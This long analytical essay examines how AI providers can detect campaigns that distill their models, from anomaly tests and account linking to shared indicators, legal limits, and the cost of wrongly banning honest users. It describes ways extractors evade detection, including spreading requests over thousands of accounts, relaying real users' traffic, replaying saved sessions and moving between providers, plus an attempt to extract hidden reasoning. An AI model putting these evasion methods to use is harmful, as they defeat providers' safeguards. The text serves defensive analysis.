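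In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2014) looked for Facebook accounts that sold or faked "likes". They described each user by the number of likes per day over six months, the number in each of 224 page categories, and the entropy of those categories on each day. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that explain most of the variation among users. About five patterns were enough to describe ordinary behaviour.

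If *x* is the list of one user's measurements and the columns of *P* are the five patterns, the part they leave unexplained is

*r* = *x* − *P* *P*ᵀ *x*.

The method flags the user if the sum of the squares of the remainder *r* is too large. Someone who likes many pages every weekend may have a small remainder because many other people do the same, while a paid account that likes an odd combination of pages at odd times has a large one. The method needs only a sample in which most users behave normally, not labelled examples of misconduct.

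A detector that combined several features caught 66% of the misbehaving accounts at a stated false-positive rate of 0.3%. At the same rate, a simple limit on likes per day caught 26%, and a limit on categories per day caught 49%. This is good evidence for combining features, but the 66% is an average, and the detection rate differed greatly between types of account.

| Type of account | Flagged | Total | Share |
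|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from black-market services | 2,987 | 3,254 | 92% |
| Members of networks that trade likes | 269 | 902 | 30% |
| Compromised by malware | 171 | 1,040 | 16% |

The method would have caught 46% if the three types had been equally common. It did worst on compromised accounts, where the owner's normal activity continued alongside the malware's. The closest equivalents to compromised accounts at an AI provider are stolen API keys and resellers' accounts that serve real customers.

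The false-positive rate of 0.3% may also be too low. The method flagged up to 3.3% of the normal users, and Viswanath and colleagues subtracted 3% because Facebook estimated that about that share of all its accounts were undesirable. But their normal users were their own friends and members of two computer-science groups, whom they chose partly because such people were less likely to have malware. If fewer than 3% of these users were misbehaving, the true rate was above 0.3%.

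### Tests on requests to language models

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares a batch of requests with a sample of normal ones. It converts both to embeddings and calculates

*D* = *s*(batch, batch) + *s*(normal, normal) − 2 × *s*(batch, normal),

where *s* is the average similarity between requests from the two sets. If the batch resembles normal traffic, *D* is close to zero. The detector sets its threshold by comparing normal samples with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

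The next table shows how often it detected batches of 1,500 requests when only part of each batch came from an attacker. Liu and colleagues also adapted PRADA to score whole batches and tested Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a data set.

| Method | False-positive rate | 5% attack requests | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
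| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Some of the methods worked much better when they flagged scores that were too low as well as too high, which fits the earlier point about narrow and unusually broad accounts.

The detector works much better on large batches. On a smaller set of tests with 10% attack requests, it caught 93.6% of batches of 1,500 but only 4.8% of batches of 100. An account at Alibaba's peak rate of 857 exchanges a day would fill a batch of 1,500 in under two days. One of the accounts in Moonshot's relay, at 5.6 exchanges a day, would take about 268 days.

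The false-positive rate would probably be higher than 0.3% for real customers. Most of the normal requests came from public data sets for particular tasks, such as collections of film reviews, and each batch of them was a random sample from the same pool as the reference. A real customer's requests are not a random sample of everyone's, so the furniture shop's bot would differ from general traffic in every batch.

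Khilar's experiments support this concern. The same kind of detector, tested on whole weeks of real chat traffic, raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although its threshold was meant to allow them in only 1%. It caught a simulated maths campaign in 60% of weeks.

The detector also weakens when its "normal" sample already contains attack requests. When these made up 1% of Liu and colleagues' reference data, the detector caught 31.0% of batches with 5% attack requests, down from 59.7%. When they made up 5% of the reference data, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches, because clean traffic now looked abnormal.

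*Let Them Steal* (2026) has more encouraging results for heavy honest users, though only in simulation. Its detector, designed for medical questions, gives each session a suspicion score and sets a trap for the user once the score reaches 0.6. No simulated honest user triggered the trap. Students who prepared for an exam by asking for one definition after another came closest, with 95% of their scores at or below 0.57. With such a small margin, real students might well trigger it sometimes.

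Khilar tested campaigns that divide their requests among many accounts. In each simulated week, 50 accounts sent about 1,640 requests, or fewer than five a day each. A test that scored accounts one at a time caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 5.3%. Tests that looked for groups of similar accounts did much better. In a final trial on 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design them, they caught maths campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each trial, a far larger share than a large provider would face.

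The results also varied with the subject of the requests. In the earlier weeks, one of the group tests caught 93% of campaigns that used generated maths questions, 62% of those that used coding problems and only 1% of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. It also raised a false alarm in about 80% of the weeks when a few honest accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions to evaluate a model. Khilar therefore describes the method as a detector of coordinated changes in subject, not of extraction.

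### Mixed, relayed and replayed conversations

Suppose the honest customers of a proxy reseller's account spread their requests evenly over 20 subjects. If distillation on a single subject made up 5% of the account's traffic, the effective number of subjects would fall only from 20 to 19.6. Even if distillation made up half the traffic, the effective number would be 8.1, which is higher than the single person's in the earlier example.

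The provider can improve on this by dividing an account's requests into groups before scoring them. Among 1,500 requests, 75 built on one template form a clear group even though they are only 5% of the total. But some of the reseller's other customers will use templates too, so the provider still has to judge what each group is for.

Mixing in ordinary requests normally makes a distillation campaign less effective. When ordinary requests made up half of Khilar's maths campaigns, a small student model lost between 24% and 48% of the improvement it would otherwise have made from the same number of requests. The operator had to use part of the campaign's own requests on material that taught the student nothing. A reseller doesn't have to do this, because its customers supply the ordinary requests and pay for them.

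An account with many hidden users may instead look too varied for one person. Its requests might span a dozen languages, several unrelated jobs and working hours from different parts of the world. This is useful evidence of resale, but an aggregator that is open about its business has the same pattern.

Relayed traffic is harder still to recognise. The people whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude asked real questions, read the answers and followed up on them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of particular coding tools and relayed those of selected users. The resulting traffic would consist largely of genuine programming sessions, which a provider expects from a developer's account.

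Khilar proved a limit on how often any test can catch a campaign whose requests follow exactly the same pattern as those of honest users. If a matching group of honest users appears in a share π of weeks, a test that raises false alarms in a share α of weeks can catch the campaign in at most α ÷ π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in half of all weeks, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch the campaign in at most 2% of weeks. Real relays may not match honest users so closely, because one account might interleave several people's conversations or carry only the requests that the operator considers valuable. Khilar's experiments did not simulate a relay, so they don't show how much such differences would help detection.

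Replayed conversations contain more clues. Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own MiMo models and later sent them through Claude. People wrote the questions, but they were responding to MiMo. If the software sends the original conversation unchanged, the history contains answers that Claude never gave, which a provider that keeps records could check. If it has Claude answer each turn afresh, some of the person's replies may not fit the new answers, and the next message may arrive too soon for anyone to have read the last answer. None of these signs is conclusive, because honest developers also switch models during a conversation and rerun old sessions to compare models.

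Xiaomi also had Claude turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges and write both sides of new ones. Software probably sent these instructions in a standard form, so they may have been easier to recognise than the conversations they were applied to.

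## Adding up accounts that look ordinary one by one

An operator with enough accounts can keep each one within the normal range, as Khilar's simulated campaigns did with fewer than five requests per account a day. A provider can still detect the campaign if it works out which accounts belong together and tests them as a group. Averaging across the group cancels out most of the random differences between accounts and leaves the small deviations they share.

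### How small deviations accumulate

Let *z* be an account's score against its peers, in standard deviations. If *n* honest accounts vary independently, the standard deviation of their average score is 1 ÷ √*n*. The group's own score is therefore

*Z* = (average *z*) × √*n*.

An account with a *z* of 0.2 is unremarkable, because about 42% of honest accounts score higher. But if 400 linked accounts average 0.2, the group scores 0.2 × √400 = 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 groups of independent honest accounts would score that high.

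Among the invented mixed subscribers, whose median is 20 exchanges a day, a score of 0.2 corresponds to about 26 exchanges a day. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba also averaged about 26. If each of those nearly 25,000 accounts had sent 26 exchanges every day, the group would have scored about 31.

The smaller the deviation, the more accounts the provider has to link. To reach a group score of 4, it needs 400 accounts that each deviate by 0.2, 1,600 that deviate by 0.1, or 6,400 that deviate by 0.05.

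Unusually low group scores are suspicious too. The 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged 5.6 requests a day. If they shared the work equally, each would score about −1 and the group about −70. Software that divides work evenly also makes accounts too similar, which narrows the spread of their scores. In a group of 400 honest accounts, the standard deviation of *z* should be 1, give or take about 0.035. A standard deviation of 0.5 would be very strange, even if the group's average were normal.

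The provider must not choose the group using the quantity it is testing. If it picked the 400 busiest of 10,000 honest accounts, their average *z* would be about 2.15 and their group score 43, even though none of them had coordinated.

### When honest accounts move together

The formula assumes that honest accounts vary independently. If the average correlation between two accounts' scores is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the group's average becomes

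√((1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

The next table shows how this changes the score of a group whose accounts average 0.2.

| Correlation between accounts | Group score, 400 accounts | Group score, 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 28.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice between two accounts, but it keeps the group score from rising above 2 no matter how many accounts the provider links.

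Activity on honest accounts can become correlated in several ways. If thousands of people connect the same coding app to their own accounts, an update that makes the app check its work twice will increase use on all of them at once. Students in a class may give a model the same assignment during the same lesson, from the same network. Nearly everyone's use may rise on the day a new model comes out.

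The provider can largely remove the release-day effect by comparing each account with its peers on that day. To correct for the effects of shared apps and classes, it needs to know how much the averages of ordinary groups vary. If the averages of groups of 400 people who use the same app have a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.05, a group that averages 0.2 scores 1.3 instead of 4.

### Ways of linking accounts

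Accounts can share several kinds of evidence, and each has innocent explanations.

| Link | What the provider compares | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Card numbers, billing addresses, issuers of virtual cards | An employer pays for several people |
| Network and device | Network addresses, software versions and settings | An office, a university or a shared privacy service |
| Identical prompts | Templates and long passages that recur across accounts | A popular app or a published tutorial |
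| Synchronised timing | When accounts start, pause and resume | A service outage, or jobs scheduled on the hour |
| Succession | One account starts as another closes | A customer replaces an account after a mistaken ban |

The DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic described in February had three of these links (payment methods, identical patterns and timing). They were probably more useful for detection than the traffic's modest volume. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts across several access routes, and Anthropic said the variety of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

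A link between accounts is stronger when few other accounts share it. Two accounts that use a payment card no other customer has used are probably connected in some way, while two of the 30,000 people on a university's network may never have met. The provider should likewise give little weight to matching prompts when the shared text is the standard instructions of a popular app.

Succession is unusual because the provider controls its timing by choosing when to ban an account. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unrelated account with similar requests starts within ten minutes of a ban. If the provider bans five accounts at randomly chosen times and an account with similar requests starts within ten minutes of each ban, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

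Weak links can join unrelated accounts into one very large group. If account A shares a card with B, B shares a network with C, and C shares a prompt with D, then A and D end up in the same group even though they have nothing in common. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs. If the provider mistakenly linked just 2 in every 100,000 pairs at random, each account would have two false links on average, and about 80% of accounts would end up in a single group. Requiring two different kinds of evidence for each link makes this much less likely.

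Even correct links may not isolate a campaign, because a proxy network also serves unrelated customers. Suppose distillation added 5% to the traffic of every account in the network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic reported. An account that normally sends 20 requests would send 21, a deviation of about 0.04 standard deviations. The network's combined score would be 5.2 if the accounts were independent, but only 1.1 if the correlation between accounts were 0.001. It would be better to link the accounts first, then search their combined traffic for requests built on the same template, since ordinary customers would send few or none of those.

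### SynchroTrap

Social networks have dealt with coordinated accounts for longer than AI providers have. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which looks for accounts that repeatedly do similar things at about the same time. It ran at Facebook and Instagram for over ten months.

Cao and colleagues give the example of 450 Facebook accounts that promoted diet pills by uploading photos. Over a week, these accounts uploaded many photos from a small set of network addresses. The uploads of 450 randomly chosen normal accounts were much more spread out in time and came from many more addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest the difference is economic, because operators control many accounts from a limited number of machines, often for a limited time, and their customers may order a certain number of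 likes or followers by a deadline.

SynchroTrap works in six steps:

1. Separate the actions by type, such as photo uploads and page likes, because a campaign may coordinate only one type.
2. Record each action as a user, a time and a "constraint object", such as the network address it came from or the page it promoted.
3. Count two actions by different users as a match if they have the same constraint object and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
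4. For each pair of users, calculate the share of their actions that match over a period such as a week. This is the Jaccard similarity *J* from the search for near-duplicate requests, with actions in place of runs of words.
5. Group similar users by "single-linkage" clustering, in which an account can join a group if it is similar enough to at least one member.
6. Flag every group that exceeds a chosen size.

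For example, account A uploads photos from one address at 9:00, 11:30, 14:10 and 18:00. Account B uploads from the same address at 9:20, 11:10, 14:40 and 20:30. With a window of one hour, each account's first three uploads match and its last does not. The two accounts have eight uploads in total, or five if each matched pair counts once, so *J* = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Comparing every pair of Facebook's more than 600 million daily users would have been impractical. SynchroTrap therefore compares only users who share a constraint object, and it processes the data in daily or hourly pieces before combining the results. On 200 machines, processing a day's data took a few hours, and combining a week's results took about 15 hours.

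In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns, an average of roughly 1,700 per campaign. Security specialists inspected a random sample of the accounts it caught, and the results suggested that more than 99% of the accounts caught were malicious. That figure doesn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that operators could spread out their actions to avoid detection, but argue that SynchroTrap would still limit the rate of malicious actions, even for someone with unlimited accounts.

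### Adapting the method to model requests

SynchroTrap suits AI providers because it can handle repeated actions, and an account can send the same kind of request to a model thousands of times. An earlier system, CopyCatch, assumed that a user could perform an action, such as liking a particular page, only once.

The constraint object would have to change, because a request to a model has no equivalent of the page that a fake like targets. The provider could instead use a payment card, a network address or the fingerprint of a prompt template. For traffic from an aggregator, the template would be the better choice, because the network address would be the aggregator's own.

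The time window would have to change too. If an unrelated account sends *r* requests an hour at random times, the chance that at least one falls within *w* hours of a given request is 1 − e^(−2*rw*). The next table gives this chance for the average request rate of Alibaba's accounts in the June letter and for the campaign's later peak rate.

| Requests per day | Window of one hour | One minute | One second |
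|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 89% | 3.5% | 0.06% |
| 857 | Almost 100% | 70% | 2% |

A one-hour window is therefore far too long for busy accounts that share a common constraint object, such as a popular app's template. But a very short window could miss a campaign that uses load balancing, where software gives each new request to whichever account is free. Those accounts may take turns and seldom send requests in the same second. The provider could instead compare their hourly totals, which could still rise and fall together as the queue of prompts fills and empties.

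Accounts working through a shared list of tasks can also repeat each other's requests less often than chance would predict. Suppose 400 accounts send 25 questions each from a public set of 10,000. If each question were chosen at random, about 6,300 different questions would appear, many of them more than once. If an operator divided the list among the accounts, all 10,000 would appear exactly once. No single account's requests would reveal this pattern. A research group that split a benchmark among its members' accounts would also produce it.

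The results would also be harder to check. Facebook's specialists could look at a photo of diet pills and decide whether it was spam, but an AI provider's specialists can confirm only that accounts are coordinated, not that anyone is training a model on the outputs. A detector could therefore have a precision above 99% for coordination and a much lower precision for distillation.

### Enterprise-scale throughput as a group measure

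The NSA, CISA and FBI don't define "enterprise-scale throughput" in their executive summary, and Help Net Security applies the term to individual subscriptions. That interpretation would miss an operator who divides the work among thousands of accounts, as the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of doing. A more useful interpretation is the combined volume of a group of linked accounts, when no declared customer explains that volume.

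The provider adds up the linked accounts' exchanges and looks for a customer who would explain the total, such as a company with a contract, a known aggregator or a verified university. It then checks whether the volume suits that customer's size and product. The invented mixed subscribers average about 49 exchanges a day, above their median of 20, because a few heavy users raise the mean. The provider should therefore expect about 30,000 exchanges a day if 600 students subscribe from one university's network. The same volume would be much more suspicious from 600 accounts that share a template and a source of virtual cards but have no known organisation behind them.

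On the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges. The same number of unrelated customers from a mix of subscribers would send about 170,000, so the group sent more than 17 times as many.

The campaign in the June letter is a harder case. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, about half of what 25,000 unrelated subscribers would send, so its accounts would look quiet individually. The total would look suspicious only after the provider linked the accounts and found a single customer sending as much as an organisation of about 13,000 average subscribers.

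### The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines protected reasoning as a model's internal record of working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. The campaign began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a relevant extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

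That is about four such requests per user over two days. Two requests a day would score −1.7 among the mixed subscribers, so a volume cut-off would have missed these users unless they were also sending many other requests. OpenAI connected them through their prompts. On further investigation, it found related prompt patterns across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and it said it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July.

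Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users "had climbed to 15,000" by that date. The Tribune's version suggests that OpenAI found many of them by widening its search, so the campaign may not have grown so quickly. If the extra 11,000 users were already active on 24 July, the original search missed nearly three-quarters of the cluster.

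OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the company did not say how many users had links to Moonshot or how many of the extraction attempts succeeded. Earlier in July, Moonshot had denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

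Similar prompts are good evidence that people are using the same technique, but weaker evidence that they work for the same organisation. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested a related weakness in early July, around the time OpenAI first saw the suspicious activity. The researchers later reported the weakness to OpenAI, which confirmed it. Some techniques can also spread through online forums, so OpenAI's caution about attributing the activity to a single actor seems justified.

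OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its monitoring for related networks. It also strengthened its protections for hidden reasoning and added checks that can withhold output that might expose it. Some of the activity had moved through other companies' services, so OpenAI worked with those providers to disrupt the accounts there. It shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. It still has to ensure that models hosted by partners have the same protections as its own tools.

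### What each company misses

The American agencies report that Chinese AI companies spread their operations across providers, platforms and access routes so that no single company can see the whole campaign. They also describe automated failover, in which blocked traffic moves to another route. The company that blocked the traffic sees only that the customer has gone, while the company that receives it sees only a new customer or an existing one whose use has grown.

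Splitting the accounts among companies also weakens each company's group test. If 1,600 linked accounts deviate by 0.2, they score 8 when one company sees them all. Divided equally among 16 companies, they give each company a group of 100 and a score of 2, which is easy to dismiss. The companies could recover the original score by adding their scores and dividing by the square root of the number of companies (16 × 2 ÷ √16 = 8). They could do this without exchanging customer records, but they would need a way to choose the same group, and their customers' ordinary use would have to vary independently.

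A shared indicator can define that group, such as the fingerprint of a prompt template, a network address, a payment identifier or the times at which traffic stopped. If one company finds a template on 400 accounts and sends its fingerprint to a cloud platform, the platform can search for the same template in traffic it is allowed to inspect. The platform may also hold identity and payment records that the model's developer lacks. Comparing when one company bans accounts with when new traffic appears at another could reveal that an operator moves its traffic between companies after a ban.

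Shared prompt templates would be less useful for connecting accounts if an operator wanted different capabilities from each model. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies try to distill the best features of each American model, so the prompts sent to Claude for coding may have little in common with those sent to Gemini for images. Payment and network evidence could still connect the accounts.

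Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. According to Claw Times, Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the other two declined to comment. None of the three has published how many campaigns the exchange has helped to uncover.

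### Legal limits on sharing

Indicators can contain information about people. European data-protection law treats a network address as personal data if a company can reasonably tie it to a person. A company that wants to share the address needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and must share no more than that purpose requires. Prompts are more sensitive because they may include medical details or trade secrets. A business customer's contract may also forbid the provider from keeping or sharing them.

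Replacing an internet address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, offers little protection. The older, still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient could hash them all and look up the match. Private set intersection is safer. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the entries on both their lists without revealing the rest. It works best for exact matches, such as card numbers, and less well for reworded prompts.

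Competition law matters because the companies are rivals. Exchanging prices, customer lists or sales volumes could help them coordinate commercially, and an agreement to refuse the same customers could amount to an illegal boycott. It is probably safer for them to share evidence of abuse and let each company decide separately how to respond. The Slop News, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that AI companies are unsure what existing antitrust guidance allows and would benefit from clearer direction from the US government. This concern is plausible, though the report is thinly sourced.

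The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce this kind of uncertainty. It protected companies from legal claims, including antitrust claims, when they shared indicators of cyber threats, and required them to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress gave the law an expiry date, so the protection depends on renewal. The law's definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Stolen API keys would probably qualify as a threat, but a campaign that used ordinary paid subscriptions might not.

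## Who is wrongly flagged, and what it costs them

A test can catch most of a campaign and still flag more legitimate accounts than campaign accounts. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends on the share of campaign accounts it catches, its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts it flags), and the base rate (the share of all accounts that belong to a campaign).

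### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillation campaigns, a base rate of 0.24%. The total is invented, but 24,000 is about the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February. The next table shows the results of a test that catches 90% of campaign accounts and flags 1% of legitimate ones.

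| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 21,600 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Legitimate accounts | 99,760 | 9,876,240 | 9,976,000 |
| All accounts | 121,360 | 9,878,640 | 10,000,000 |

The precision is 21,600 ÷ 121,360, or about 18%. The test correctly clears 99% of legitimate accounts, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags make up more than four-fifths of all flagged accounts.

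To reach 90% precision, the test could flag at most 2,400 legitimate accounts along with the 21,600 campaign accounts. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.024%, or one legitimate account in 4,200. The Facebook detector that Viswanath and colleagues tested caught 66% of misbehaving accounts at a stated false-positive rate of 0.3%. At those rates, the hypothetical provider would flag 15,840 campaign accounts and about 29,900 legitimate ones, a precision of 35%.

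Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large sample. If a test flags none of *n* known legitimate accounts, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 0.024%, the provider needs about 12,500 such accounts with none flagged, and they have to resemble its customers in general.

The false-positive rate also covers only a single run of the test. If the provider runs the test every day and the errors are independent, a daily rate of 0.024% means that about 8% of legitimate customers receive at least one flag in a year. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a customer whose work looks suspicious on Monday will probably look suspicious on Tuesday too. Fewer customers then receive a flag, but those who do tend to receive it repeatedly.

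The share of flagged accounts that are legitimate depends as much on how rare campaign accounts are as on the test itself. Suppose the provider closes all 21,600 campaign accounts it caught and the operators do not replace them. If the next run catches 90% of the remaining 2,400 and again flags 1% of legitimate accounts, only 2% of the accounts it flags will belong to the campaign. The provider can avoid some of these errors by keeping a record of the customers it has already cleared.

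A provider can also apply the test where campaigns are more common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts opened in one week belonged to a campaign, the same test would flag 9,000 of them and 900 legitimate accounts, a precision of 91%. Anthropic's decision to restrict new API accounts first makes sense for this reason.

### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Few signals are accurate enough on their own, so a provider usually needs several. Bayes' rule shows how much each one should change its estimate. The calculation is easiest with odds, here the number of campaign accounts for each legitimate account. Before any test, the odds are 24,000 ÷ 9,976,000, or about 1 to 416. A signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio,

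*L* = (share of campaign accounts with the signal) ÷ (share of legitimate accounts with the signal).

Suppose 40% of campaign accounts reach their limit on the first day, compared with 0.5% of legitimate accounts. The likelihood ratio is 80, so the odds that an account reaching its limit that day belongs to a campaign rise from 1 ÷ 416 to 80 ÷ 416 = 0.19. That is a probability of 0.19 ÷ 1.19, or 16%.

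The second signal is a template share above 95%. If half of campaign accounts and 1% of legitimate accounts have it, its likelihood ratio is 50. If the two signals are also independent within each group, the odds that an account with both belongs to a campaign rise to 9.6 to 1, a probability of 91%.

The two signals may well not be independent. A legitimate account that reaches its limit on the first day probably runs software, and software often fills in templates. If 10% of these accounts have a template share above 95%, the second ratio falls from 50 to 5. The table gives the corresponding numbers of accounts.

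| Accounts | Campaign | Legitimate | Probability of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 24,000 | 9,976,000 | 0.24% |
| First-day limit | 9,600 | 49,880 | 16% |
| Both signals, if independent | 4,800 | 499 | 91% |
| Both signals, if correlated | 4,800 | 4,988 | 49% |

A provider that wrongly assumed the two signals were independent would believe that about one flag in ten was mistaken, when the real number was one in two. It can avoid this error by measuring the second ratio only among accounts that already have the first signal. Requiring both signals also misses four-fifths of the campaign accounts.

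All these ratios are invented. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, notes that any one of the advisory's signals may mean nothing and that the agencies are relying on the combination. But several of the signals overlap. An automated program can run without idle periods, use computing worth far more than its subscription price and reach its limit on the first day, whether or not it is part of a campaign, so these three signals together may provide little more evidence than one.

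Evidence can also lower the probability that an account belongs to a campaign. Suppose that, among accounts with both signals, 60% of the legitimate ones and 2% of the campaign ones serve a public product that the provider can check. Finding such a product then has a likelihood ratio of one-thirtieth, which lowers the probability from 49% to about 3%. A provider that looks only for suspicious features would miss this evidence.

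### Legitimate users who resemble collectors

The next table lists common kinds of honest user, the signals they are likely to trigger, and the evidence that could clear them.

| User | Signals | Evidence that could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Person running coding agents all day | High usage for the fee; no idle hours | A continuing project, and replies when an agent gets stuck |
| Benchmark researcher | Fast start; one question per conversation | A published set of questions |
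| Safety researcher | Requests for hidden reasoning; many versions of one prompt | The provider's permission or a record of published research |
| Maker of permitted synthetic data | Long outputs; high template share; no follow-up | A contract that covers the purpose |
| Single-purpose app | Narrow range of subjects; high template share | A public product whose traffic matches |
| University with shared accounts | Many users per login; shared network and payment details | Confirmation from the university |
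| Customer of a proxy reseller | Links to fraudulent accounts | Very little, because the provider does not know who the customer is |

Customers who generate synthetic data, which is model-written material used in place of collected data, are especially hard to tell apart from distillers. A hospital might have a model write 50,000 invented patient letters to test its records software. Its requests would have the same template share, output length and lack of follow-up as a distillation campaign's. The difference is what the hospital does with the letters, which the provider cannot see.

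Some customers train models on the outputs with permission. CyberScoop notes that companies and open-source organisations commonly distill other AI systems for legitimate work or research. A provider might allow a customer to train a small model to sort invoices but not to build a general-purpose assistant. Even a perfect distillation detector would then flag legitimate customers unless the provider also recorded who had permission.

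Safety researchers may deliberately send the requests that look most suspicious. To test whether a model can be tricked into revealing its reasoning, they have to try to trick it, and a careful study involves many versions of each prompt. A graduate student working alone with a personal account is harder to recognise as a researcher than someone with a formal agreement.

The customers of proxy resellers may have broken the provider's access rules, but most have no part in distillation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says these customers include university professors, students, tech workers, developers and hobbyists. Some resellers sell logs of their customers' exchanges to Chinese model makers, so a student could unknowingly supply training data and then lose access when the provider closes the reseller's account.

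Wrong flags fall mainly on people like these, so an average false-positive rate can mislead. If all 99,760 wrong flags in the invented population fell on the heaviest 5% of legitimate users, one in five of those users would receive a flag. These users often depend on the service for their work and, on a metered API, are among the provider's best customers.

### Documented mistakes

In January 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on coding tools that posed as Claude Code to get a subscription's lower prices. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts in error. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that the change also disrupted work for users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

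These filters targeted unauthorised tools, not distillation, but the same mistake could happen when detecting distillation. The filters may well have identified the tools correctly, but banning the accounts also took away the access users were paying for. Blocking only the tools would have let those users return to Claude Code. The severity of an automatic response therefore needs to be tested separately from the accuracy of the detector that triggers it.

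A mistake can also affect a whole company. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a blogging site for software developers, cites recent reports of entire companies losing access to Claude. It argues that access, administration, appeals and billing may not stay aligned when this happens. A blog post is weak evidence of how often such problems occur, but any provider that acts on groups of linked accounts runs this risk. If a provider correctly closes 99 campaign groups of 100 accounts each and mistakes a university's 600 accounts for another campaign, it is right about 99% of groups but only 94% of accounts, and all 600 people at the university lose access on the same day.

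### What the ban and appeal figures measure

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. The table also covers the three previous half-years. Its last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 10,000 bans |
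|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 37 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it closed more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting them. Some successful appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

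The reasons for bans may have changed too. Anthropic described its 2024 figures as bans for breaking its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025), and it used the same wording in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026). If the counts now include many more people who used Claude from unsupported countries, part of the increase reflects the wider range of reasons for bans.

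Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and they were not a random sample, so the 10.6% can't be read as the share of all bans that were wrong. People who believe they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than an operator with thousands of disposable accounts. But an honest customer may not know that appeals exist, or may find it quicker to switch to a competitor.

The number of wrong bans depends on two unknown shares. If *a* is the share of wrongly banned customers who appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and if every successful appeal is deserved, then

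wrong bans = successful appeals ÷ (*a* × *s*).

If 80% of wrongly banned users appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, the 42,000 successful appeals imply about 58,000 wrong bans. If only 10% appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the total is 840,000.

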